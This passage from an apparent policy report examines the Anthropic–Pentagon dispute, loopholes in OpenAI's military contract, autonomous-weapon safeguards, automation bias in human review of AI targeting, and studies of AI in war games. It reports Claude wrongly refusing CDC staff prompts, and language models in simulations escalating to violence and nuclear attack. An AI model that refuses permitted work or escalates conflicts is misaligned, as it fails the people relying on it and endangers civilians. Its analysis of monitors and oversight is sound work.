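The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible. The government had told the appeals court in early September that the two designations were separate actions under different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The majority likewise said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

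The findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Michael's memo cites both the company's contract terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as reasons for the designation. Lin gave weight to the timing, since the limits had stood for two years and the threats began only after the dispute became public. The appeals judges found that the refusal was the cause. They had already called it the impetus for the designation in an April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all, even on work unrelated to the military. The government conceded to Lin that no statute allowed this ban. It was a large part of the California case, which may account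 for some of the disagreement.

The appeals ruling matters to every supplier that can change its product and wants a say in how it is used. Under the majority's definition, OpenAI's freedom to update its classifiers is arguably a greater supply chain risk than Anthropic's position, since Anthropic could not change a version of Claude after delivery. The law allows but does not require the secretary to exclude such a supplier, so OpenAI is safe from exclusion as long as the Pentagon is content with its terms. This gives the Pentagon a strong bargaining position in any later negotiation.

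On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are thin evidence for a forecast. The September ruling stands unless the court changes it.

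### What OpenAI and other suppliers accepted

OpenAI published the main limits in its contract, so readers can compare them with the red lines the company announced. The contract allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then lists restrictions.

| OpenAI's red line | Published clause | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No directing autonomous weapons | No independent direction of them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control" | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
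| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same rules | Decisions that no rule reserves for a person |
| No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including with bought data | Unintended collection, and people in the country who are neither |

The red line on weapons is absolute, but the clause applies only where the rules require human control. Suppose Pentagon policy requires a person to approve attacks on vehicles but lets a ship's defences fire at incoming missiles on their own. The clause would stop the model from independently directing attacks on vehicles but allow it to direct the ship's defences. If the Pentagon later dropped the approval rule, the clause would no longer cover attacks on vehicles, unless the contract fixes the old policy in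 place. Existing policy may not trigger the clause at all. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a government lawyer could argue that judgment is not the same as control.

The word "independently" creates another gap. If the model picks the targets and a second program passes them to the weapon, the Pentagon could argue that the model did not direct the weapon independently. The contract also requires testing for any use of AI in "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", which suggests that it does not ban all such uses.

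The clause still has some value because a Pentagon unit that ignored the department's own policy would also put the Pentagon in breach of contract, and OpenAI could object. Without the clause, the unit would answer only to the department.

The surveillance limits changed within days. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", which might have allowed a program with a few constraints, or one that used bought data if such data didn't count as private. On 2 March OpenAI announced two more sentences. The first bars intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The second extends this to deliberate tracking or monitoring with "commercially acquired" personal information, the practice that Amodei had described four days earlier. The company also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security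 Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement, but the two published sentences don't include that promise.

The word "intentionally" allows a good deal of surveillance. If an analyst asks for everyone in contact with a foreign arms dealer, the model may return a detailed profile of the dealer's American dentist, whom nobody intended to monitor. Anthropic had raised this risk in the negotiations, that Claude would end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Some such word is probably necessary, because otherwise every stray search result would breach the contract. But the published text has no rule on deleting or sealing what the model finds by accident. It also leaves unclear whether a result counts as intended if officials know that a program regularly produces it and keep running the program.

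The first added sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which the government might read as banning only what the law already bans. The specific mention of bought data suggests a broader ban. If so, the Pentagon gave up something that Amodei says is currently legal, and accepted the kind of limit it was supposed to refuse under its own January strategy. Michael's "very close" email to Amodei two days later also suggests that the wording of the limits was not the only obstacle. Hegseth had complained in February that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations, and the Pentagon may have found a fixed clause easier to accept than a supplier that expected to be consulted about exceptions.

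OpenAI says the government could not widen the permitted uses by loosening its rules, because the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". The published clauses only partly support this. They give a date for Directive 3000.09, 25 January 2023, but only in the sentence about testing. The weapons clause refers to whatever law, regulation or policy "requires", with no date. The surveillance clauses name laws from 1947 and 1978, and lawyers normally read such references as including later amendments. An unpublished clause may settle the matter. If not, OpenAI would have to persuade a court to adopt its reading, which a phrase such as "as in force on 27 February 2026" would have made unnecessary.

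Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was harsher, dismissing the safety layer in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo of 27 February that reached the press. He wrote it as a competitor, within hours of Anthropic losing the Pentagon's business and before OpenAI announced the stronger surveillance wording. His criticism is more justified for the weapons clause, which is much weaker than the red line it is supposed to protect, than for the surveillance terms.

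Much less is known about what other suppliers accepted. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other Pentagon vendors had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every other AI company the same terms, but the public record doesn't show whether Google or xAI received them. The January strategy requires "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services, so the companies that joined the classified networks in May have presumably accepted some version of it. For open-weight models, the wording may matter little, because the supplier has no routine way to learn how a customer uses them.

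### Enforcing a limit

A supplier that suspects a breach can end the contract, block the use technically or go to court. Termination, the remedy that OpenAI names, would take the model away from payroll clerks as well as from the unit that misused it, and the supplier would lose the income. The government can also make leaving difficult. When Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude, he threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. Anthropic had already offered to help, so nobody tested the threat. Since September, a supplier also has to consider whether threatening to withdraw its model could lead to the same designation as Anthropic's.

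A supplier also has to learn of a violation before it can terminate the contract. Claude Gov, the version built for national security users, had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic's written red lines were firmer than OpenAI's, but the company had almost no way to learn whether anyone had crossed them.

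OpenAI's arrangement is stronger in one respect, because technical blocking doesn't depend on anyone discovering a breach. But a classifier can only recognise what appears in the text or data it receives. It might detect a request to rank vehicles for attack, but it can't determine from the request whether Pentagon policy requires human control over that weapon, or whether an analyst meant to collect an American's records. A limit that depends on current law or a person's intentions is therefore hard to turn into a filter. An absolute ban would be easier to program, but it would also block some lawful work.

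Blocks can also stop requests they should allow. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. The government later cited the episode in court as a reason to distrust Anthropic, although Lin found no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice or even negligence. A hostile customer can use such mistakes against a supplier that enforces its limits firmly.

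Litigation is slow. More than five months passed between Anthropic's first filing and Lin's final ruling, which is quick by the standards of federal courts. By the time the appeals court decided, the Pentagon had replaced most of Claude. Bot Mutiny reports that WIRED expects appeals could last for years. Anthropic was also challenging a public announcement and an official designation, whereas a supplier that sued over misuse of its model would first have to prove what happened on a classified network, and the government might refuse to release the evidence.

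Secrecy can hamper court cases, but court cases can also reduce it. Because the government filed its whole record of the designation on Lin's public docket, outsiders learned that the reasoning came from a single four-page memo and that Michael had stopped claiming Anthropic could switch Claude off. The people the limits are meant to protect are in the weakest position. An American whose records a model had searched did not sign the contract, would probably have no right to enforce it, and might never learn of the search.

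## Limits built into autonomous weapons

Once a drone loses its radio link, the only limits left are those its designers and commander set before launch. Few of these limits involve language models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, there is no public evidence that the Pentagon uses any frontier AI model in an autonomous weapon. The software in such weapons usually does narrower jobs, such as navigating, recognising vehicles or classifying radar tracks. Many of its limits are settings that a commander can choose and an engineer can test.

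### One munition from launch to attack

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose a crew launches four of them to destroy rocket launchers that are shelling a town. Before launch, the commander enters the target type (one model of rocket launcher), the area (a 5 km by 8 km rectangle of farmland), the duration (40 minutes) and the maximum number of attacks (two).

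Each warhead stays unarmed until the navigation system calculates that the munition is inside the box. An enemy can defeat this limit by broadcasting false satellite signals, which can make a munition over a village calculate that it is over farmland inside the box. The designer can add a second position estimate from the munition's motion sensors and keep the warhead unarmed whenever the two estimates disagree. Motion sensors drift, so if the second estimate could be off by 300 metres, the software should also shrink the box by 300 metres on every side.

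Inside the box, image-recognition software looks for the chosen model of launcher. Suppose it recognises 90% of real launchers and mistakes one in 200 other vehicles for a launcher. If the box contains two launchers and 500 other vehicles, the software will on average detect 1.8 launchers and 2.5 false targets, so most of its detections will be wrong. With only 20 other vehicles in the box, it will average 0.1 false targets. A commander can therefore prevent more mistakes by choosing an area with few other vehicles than an engineer can by halving the software's error rate. Even perfect recognition would not show whether the launcher's crew was trying to surrender.

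A time limit on the munition's search matters because the commander's knowledge of the area goes out of date. A bus at 60 km/h covers 40 km in 40 minutes, so a road that was empty at launch could be full of evacuees before the search ends. A clock is easy to build and hard to jam, but the limit fails if the commander bases it on the munition's battery life instead of on how long the information will stay accurate.

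The limit of two attacks is harder to enforce. Each of the four munitions can attack only once, but if jamming stops them from communicating, all four could attack without detecting the others' attacks. A safer design is to choose before launch which two munitions can attack and restrict the other two to searching.

At 2:22 one munition detects what appears to be a launcher beside a barn. It sends a picture to the crew and begins its dive, which will continue unless someone sends an abort command. A soldier sees children near the vehicle and sends the command, and the munition climbs away. Jamming could have blocked the command, or the command could have arrived too late for the munition to pull up. An enemy could also send fake abort commands to protect its launchers, so the munition has to verify that each command came from its own crew.

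The soldier might prefer to take manual control and fly the munition around the barn for a better look. But steering requires live video, which needs far more bandwidth than a one-word abort command, so jamming will usually disable manual control before it blocks the abort command. Someone who takes over during a dive also has only seconds to work out where the munition is heading. The designer could allow manual control while the munition is circling and only the abort command during the dive.

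A commander must decide in advance what a munition will do if the enemy completely jams its communications link. If it carries on, it may attack when nobody can call it off. If it disarms itself and crashes in an empty field, the enemy can use jammers to protect its launchers. One compromise is to let it circle for two minutes and disarm itself if the link doesn't return. Disarming can also fail, leaving a live warhead where a farmer may find it.

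### Whether a person has time to intervene

A person can stop an action only if noticing the problem, deciding what to do and transmitting the command together take less time than the action. If these steps take *N*, *D* and *S* seconds, the condition is

*N* + *D* + *S* < *T*,

where *T* is the time from the first sign of a problem until the action becomes irreversible.

Suppose the munition begins its dive 1,000 metres from the target at 50 metres per second. It would hit after 20 seconds but cannot pull up in the last 3 seconds, so *T* is 17 seconds. Suppose instead that a missile-defence battery detects an incoming object 40 seconds before impact. Its software needs 10 seconds to track and classify the object, and an interceptor must launch at least 15 seconds before impact. If the battery waits as long as it can before firing, the crew has 15 seconds to stop a mistaken launch.

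| Situation (invented figures, in seconds) | Available (*T*) | Notice | Decide | Transmit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person watches one munition | 17 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 to spare |
| One person watches eight munitions | 17 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 2 too late |
| Battery crew assesses one object | 15 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 3 to spare |
| Battery crew assesses three objects in turn | 15 | 3 | 24 | 1 | 13 too late |

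More staff would help in both failing cases. Holding fire also gives the battery's crew time, but it leaves no time to fire a second interceptor if the first misses.

If the operator runs out of time, the result depends on the weapon's default. A battery that needs approval will not fire, so a real missile will get through, while one that fires unless someone objects may hit a friendly aircraft. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants US law to guarantee five seconds, but these would cover only the decision, so designers would have to allow extra time for noticing and transmitting.

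### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Operators who have enough time to decide can still make the wrong decision. In March 2003, the crew of a US Patriot battery in Kuwait had about a minute to decide whether to fire at an object that their computer had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired. The object was a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, and both airmen aboard died.

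A British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado matched them. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery had no link to the wider air-defence network, where other units might have recognised the aircraft. Training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, which encourages automation bias, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

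On 2 April another Patriot unit detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars. According to Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, the launchers were on standby, which prevented them from firing. An officer then ordered the crew to bring them to "ready". That order sounds like a preparation, but the system was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired as soon as they were ready. The interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

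The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. A system that misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 would therefore produce about four false targets, almost half the number of real ones. The automatic settings suited a heavy missile attack, but nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

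Preventing both accidents would have required fixing more than one fault. Narrower criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles might have saved the Tornado but not the F/A-18, because the second unit was reacting to a ballistic missile that did not exist. A separate command to fire, which a change in launcher status could not trigger, might have saved the F/A-18 but probably not the Tornado, because the first unit meant to fire.

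### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon sets its own limits on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input, even if a person supervises it and can override it.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. The loitering munition in the example is autonomous because its commander chose a model of launcher and left the munition to find one. If the crew had spotted a launcher on video and sent the munition after it, the same hardware would have been semi-autonomous.

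The semi-autonomous category also includes missiles that lock on to a target after launch, as long as crews use tactics that make it likely the missile will detect only the chosen target. A weapon's category can therefore depend on how a crew uses it, which can cause confusion. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" a critical gap.

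The directive's central rule requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for both categories, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the 2012 version never used the phrase "human in the loop". A commander might meet the standard by judging the target type, area and time limit before launch. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) observes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, which a Senate committee now wants to supply.

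A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further human input. This rule doesn't forbid a munition that has lost its link from attacking within those limits. If it can't complete the attack within them, it must stop, because it can't get further input. Users must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off. The weapon also needs protection against tampering and hacking, and the relevant staff must be able to audit and explain its technology and data sources.

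Testers must use realistic conditions, include an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour nobody anticipated. After a software change, they must check that critical safety features still work. Autonomous weapons that need senior approval must also have a monitoring system before the military fields them, to catch changes in their data, use or surroundings that could cause failures.

Military AI projects may not always follow such rules. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed officials from 10 Pentagon AI projects, not all of them weapons. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's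 guidelines for responsible AI.

The directive calls for designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, but gives no figure for what is acceptable. It adds that reducing them does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Unless it qualifies for an exemption, an autonomous weapon needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. These officials check the arrangements for human judgment, the limits on time and area, the risk to people and objects that are not targets,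 the testing, the training and the legal review. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially, so a retrained image-recognition model might require one.

| Exempt from senior review | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | A missile that homes in on a tank its crew has selected |
| Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by equipment | A ship's gun that shoots down missiles |
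| Supervised weapons that attack equipment in order to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels | A gun that guards an uncrewed boat |
| Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | A device that disables a drone's electronics |

The exemptions for defensive weapons make sense where a crew would otherwise run out of time, but they also cover a supervised battery like the Patriot. They apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, which can include equipment with people inside, such as an aircraft. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's standards for testing, training and human judgment, but can go ahead without review by senior officials outside the service that wants them.

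In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if one of the officials who would conduct it requests a waiver. The waiver does not cover the basic requirements for human judgment and testing. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, even those that target people. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to help officials with the review, but it imposed no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones or software that is not a weapon, such as a model that recommends targets to a planning staff. A House committee wants to extend it to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change" in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (Air & Space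 Forces Magazine).

Outsiders can't judge how strictly officials apply the review. In a 2019 report cited in Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through it. The Pentagon may have proposed no weapon that needed a review, treated every candidate as exempt, or kept the reviews secret. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials still declined to discuss particular weapons after the 2023 revision.

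### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest public text. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. It also argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. That definition would cover some planning software that the directive now excludes.

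Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons could put US troops and allies at risk (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The update could also affect OpenAI's contract, because its clause on autonomous weapons depends on what Pentagon policy requires.

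### Whether software can apply the law of armed conflict

A boundary on a map is easy to turn into a rule for a computer. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed programming the law itself. In research for the US Army in the late 2000s, he designed an "ethical governor", a program that sits between a robot's planning software and its weapons and checks every proposed attack.

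The governor first blocks any attack that the law of armed conflict or the rules of engagement prohibit, such as an attack on a working hospital. If nothing prohibits the attack, it checks that the robot's orders call for force. Finally, it compares weapons and aiming points and picks the option that would achieve the objective with the least expected harm to civilians. If even that option would cause more harm than the target's military importance allows, it blocks the attack. In one simulated mission, the governor stopped a drone from firing on enemy fighters who had gathered in a cemetery.

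Arkin argued that such a robot might eventually obey the law better than soldiers do. It has no fear or anger, and it can hold fire when the facts are unclear because it does not have to protect itself. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Comparing machines with real soldiers instead of ideal ones is fair, but a software fault could make every robot in a fleet commit the same violation.

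The governor also depends on the information it receives. A simulation can supply this information directly, but in the field it comes from cameras and image-recognition software. If that software mistakes a farmer's shovel for a rifle, the governor will apply its rules for armed fighters to an unarmed farmer.

Proportionality would be difficult to program even with perfect sensors. Suppose an attack on a rocket launcher would probably kill two civilians. Many commanders would consider the attack proportionate if the launcher were about to fire on a crowded evacuation route, but few would if a ceasefire were ten minutes away and the launcher's crew were packing up. The munition's camera might show almost the same picture in both cases.

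An international tribunal has framed the proportionality test as what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected. Applying it requires judgment about a particular situation. Arkin's governor still relies on a person for that judgment because, before launch, someone has to enter the target's importance and the harm it would justify. That judgment may be out of date by the time the weapon attacks.

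Armed forces sometimes use numbers for civilian harm. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US air commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. This threshold determined who had to make the judgment, not whether the strike was proportionate.

A weapon doesn't need to weigh civilian harm against military advantage if its rule for attacking is stricter than the law. For example, a commander could set a loitering munition not to attack when its sensors detect anyone except the target launcher's crew within 100 metres. This rule would prevent some lawful attacks, and an enemy could exploit it by parking launchers beside houses. But when the munition doesn't attack, a person can still review the situation and send another weapon.

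## Human review of AI recommendations about targets and escalation

When a decision-support system recommends an attack, a person can still look at the evidence and reject the recommendation. Human approval is the most common guardrail for such systems, partly because a military can add it to any software without changing the model. It also fits the existing chain of command. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of even nuclear use.

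Human approval is a safeguard only if the reviewer can judge the recommendation. Suppose software recommends a strike on a house that it has labelled a weapons store. The reviewing officer needs enough time to examine the evidence, including some from a source other than the software, such as new drone video, because rereading the software's summary won't expose a mistake in it. The officer also needs the skill to tell rocket crates from farm supplies, and the authority to stop the strike without permission from whoever wants it.

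Finally, rejecting a recommendation must not harm the officer's career. This is hard to arrange because wrongful rejections are often easier to notice than wrongful approvals. If the officer rejects a strike on a real weapons store, rockets stored there may be fired the next day, whereas a mistaken strike on a family's house may be recorded as a success.

### Meaningful human control and human judgment

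Diplomats and campaigners often ask for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase in 2013, during the debate about autonomous weapons, but no treaty defines it. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, so that it holds back when they would see a reason to. The result must also be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and their own moral responsibility for it. An officer's approval of a target list does not meet this second condition if the officer doesn't know how the software built the list.

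The United States prefers the term "human judgment", which Directive 3000.09 requires, to "human control". Control suggests that someone can steer or stop the weapon, while judgment can come entirely before launch. A pilot who fires a radar-homing missile has used judgment but has no control over it afterwards. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States also argued that a person can have control without judgment, for example by reflexively approving every strike a machine recommends. That is a fair warning about decision-support systems, where a person always has formal control.

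In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) call for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". They want people to keep the authority to question or override the software at every stage of targeting, especially when time is short. None of these formulas specifies how many mistakes a reviewer has to catch.

### How many errors get past the reviewers

Let *N* be the number of recommendations, *e* the share that are wrong, and *c* the share of the wrong ones that reviewers catch. The number of errors that get through is

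*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose an AI system recommends 1,000 targets, 10% of them wrong, and human reviewers catch 30% of the errors. The reviewers then approve 70 wrong targets. If they also approve all 900 correct recommendations, about 7.2% of the approved targets are wrong, compared with 10% without review.

The catch rate *c* depends on how much time the reviewers have. Suppose the error rate stays at 10%, a staff has 100 working hours for review, and a reviewer needs 14 minutes per recommendation to catch half of the errors. A simple curve that fits this is *c* = *t* / (*t* + 14), where *t* is the minutes spent on each recommendation.

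| Recommendations | Minutes for each | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12 | 46% | 27 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 30% | 70 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 18% | 165 |
| 4,000 | 1.5 | 10% | 361 |

Each doubling of the number of recommendations more than doubles the errors that reviewers miss, because there are more errors to find and less time to find each one. The curve is invented, but the same thing will happen wherever a fixed number of reviewers do worse when they hurry.

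More accurate software helps, though perhaps less than its makers expect. Halving the error rate to 5% would cut the 70 missed errors to 35 if reviewers stayed equally alert, but they may not. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found people are more likely to make mistakes by following automation when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If reviewers caught only 10% of errors instead of 30%, 45 would get through. A second reviewer who also caught 30% would cut the original 70 to 49, but only if the two reviewers' misses were independent, which is unlikely if they look at the same picture.

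### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is hard to measure in a war. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured how people respond to advice in a simple military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten rounds.

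In most rounds, the participants then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. People who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for people with perfect practice scores.

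These percentages suggest that a reviewer with a little knowledge of AI may rely on it more than one with none, so a short introductory course could increase reviewers' trust in the software before it improves their ability to spot mistakes. The percentages are not error rates, because switching is the right choice when the advice is right.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. The cadets also switched their answers almost twice as often when the AI adviser was described as well tested as when it was described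 as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the comparison group.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training reduces automation bias. The cadets volunteered, knew more about AI than the public did and took the test three years later. They were also students looking at ten pictures, with no lives at stake and no superior waiting for an answer. They had to commit to their own answer before they saw the advice. An officer whose screen shows the recommended target first may never form an independent view, so automation bias could be worse in practice. The experiment also couldn't measure what happens when software fails to raise an alert and its user doesn't notice.

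The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, or rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues report it in about 44% of the cadets' cases and 45% of the public's, but these figures are probably too high. The cadets had about 524 easy rounds with AI advice in total (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, four of the nine possible conditions). That is close to the 516 cases reported for them, so the count appears to include people who kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with.

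Algorithm aversion can still cause deaths. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgment instead.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

A fierce dispute about human review concerns Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark people as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The sister publications +972 and Local Call revealed the details in April 2024 and shared their sources' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024). The sources were anonymous Israeli intelligence officials. They said Lavender had identified 37,000 potential targets, according to Nover's *Israel's lethal AI*.

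According to a passage reproduced in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the software had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, only to make sure that the target was male. The army did this knowing that about 10% of the software's choices were errors, which included choosing people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

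If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list of 37,000 names, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that a target was male would catch an error only if the software had marked a woman, so it would miss a man wrongly marked because he had the same name as a fighter. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check the whole list in about 206 hours.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It said the computer's output was only advisory and people made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). In a statement to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify terrorists, described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation,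 they say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

No outsider has published the logs that could show how long the reviews took. But if Kahn and colleagues are right, the danger arose before the reviews, when commanders decided how low a confidence score to accept. Accepting a lower score puts more people on the list (a larger *N*) and probably raises the share who don't belong there (a larger *e*).

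Policy mattered a great deal in either version. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* says the program was meant to remove the "human bottleneck" in checking intelligence. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that officers used the Israeli systems with extensive oversight before October 2023, and that the organisation relaxed it afterwards. An organisation can still formally require a person's approval after the checking behind it has stopped. A review of the software alone might not reveal this, and Assaad and Dorsey think Lavender could in principle pass a legal weapons review.

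### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

US forces used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, according to a March Bloomberg report that Kahn and colleagues cite. The system brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Before 2026, Maven had already enabled 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps to perform about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that relied on more than 2,000.

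A smaller staff saves money and time, but it leaves fewer people who might notice that something looks wrong about a building chosen as a target. If software cuts the time needed to prepare a target from two days to two hours, the staff can use some of the time saved to review the target. But commanders in a war will often want them to use all of it to prepare more targets.

The public record doesn't show which choice US commanders made. The Pentagon has not published how many recommendations Maven produced, how many its users rejected, how long those users took, or how often the software was wrong. Shyam Sankar's figures on planning speed don't show how much checking other people did. So outsiders can't put real numbers into the formula for errors.

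Even a slow review might not have prevented the strike on the Iranian school if the reviewer had seen only the same outdated file.

### Language models in simulated crises

Commanders and political leaders also want advice on how to respond to an enemy's move, and bad advice could start or widen a war. Researchers have tested language models on such choices mostly by having the models play the leaders.

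*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), an influential early study, tested five models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model played all eight nations for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and most made rare, sudden moves to violence or nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without training on human feedback escalated most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation.

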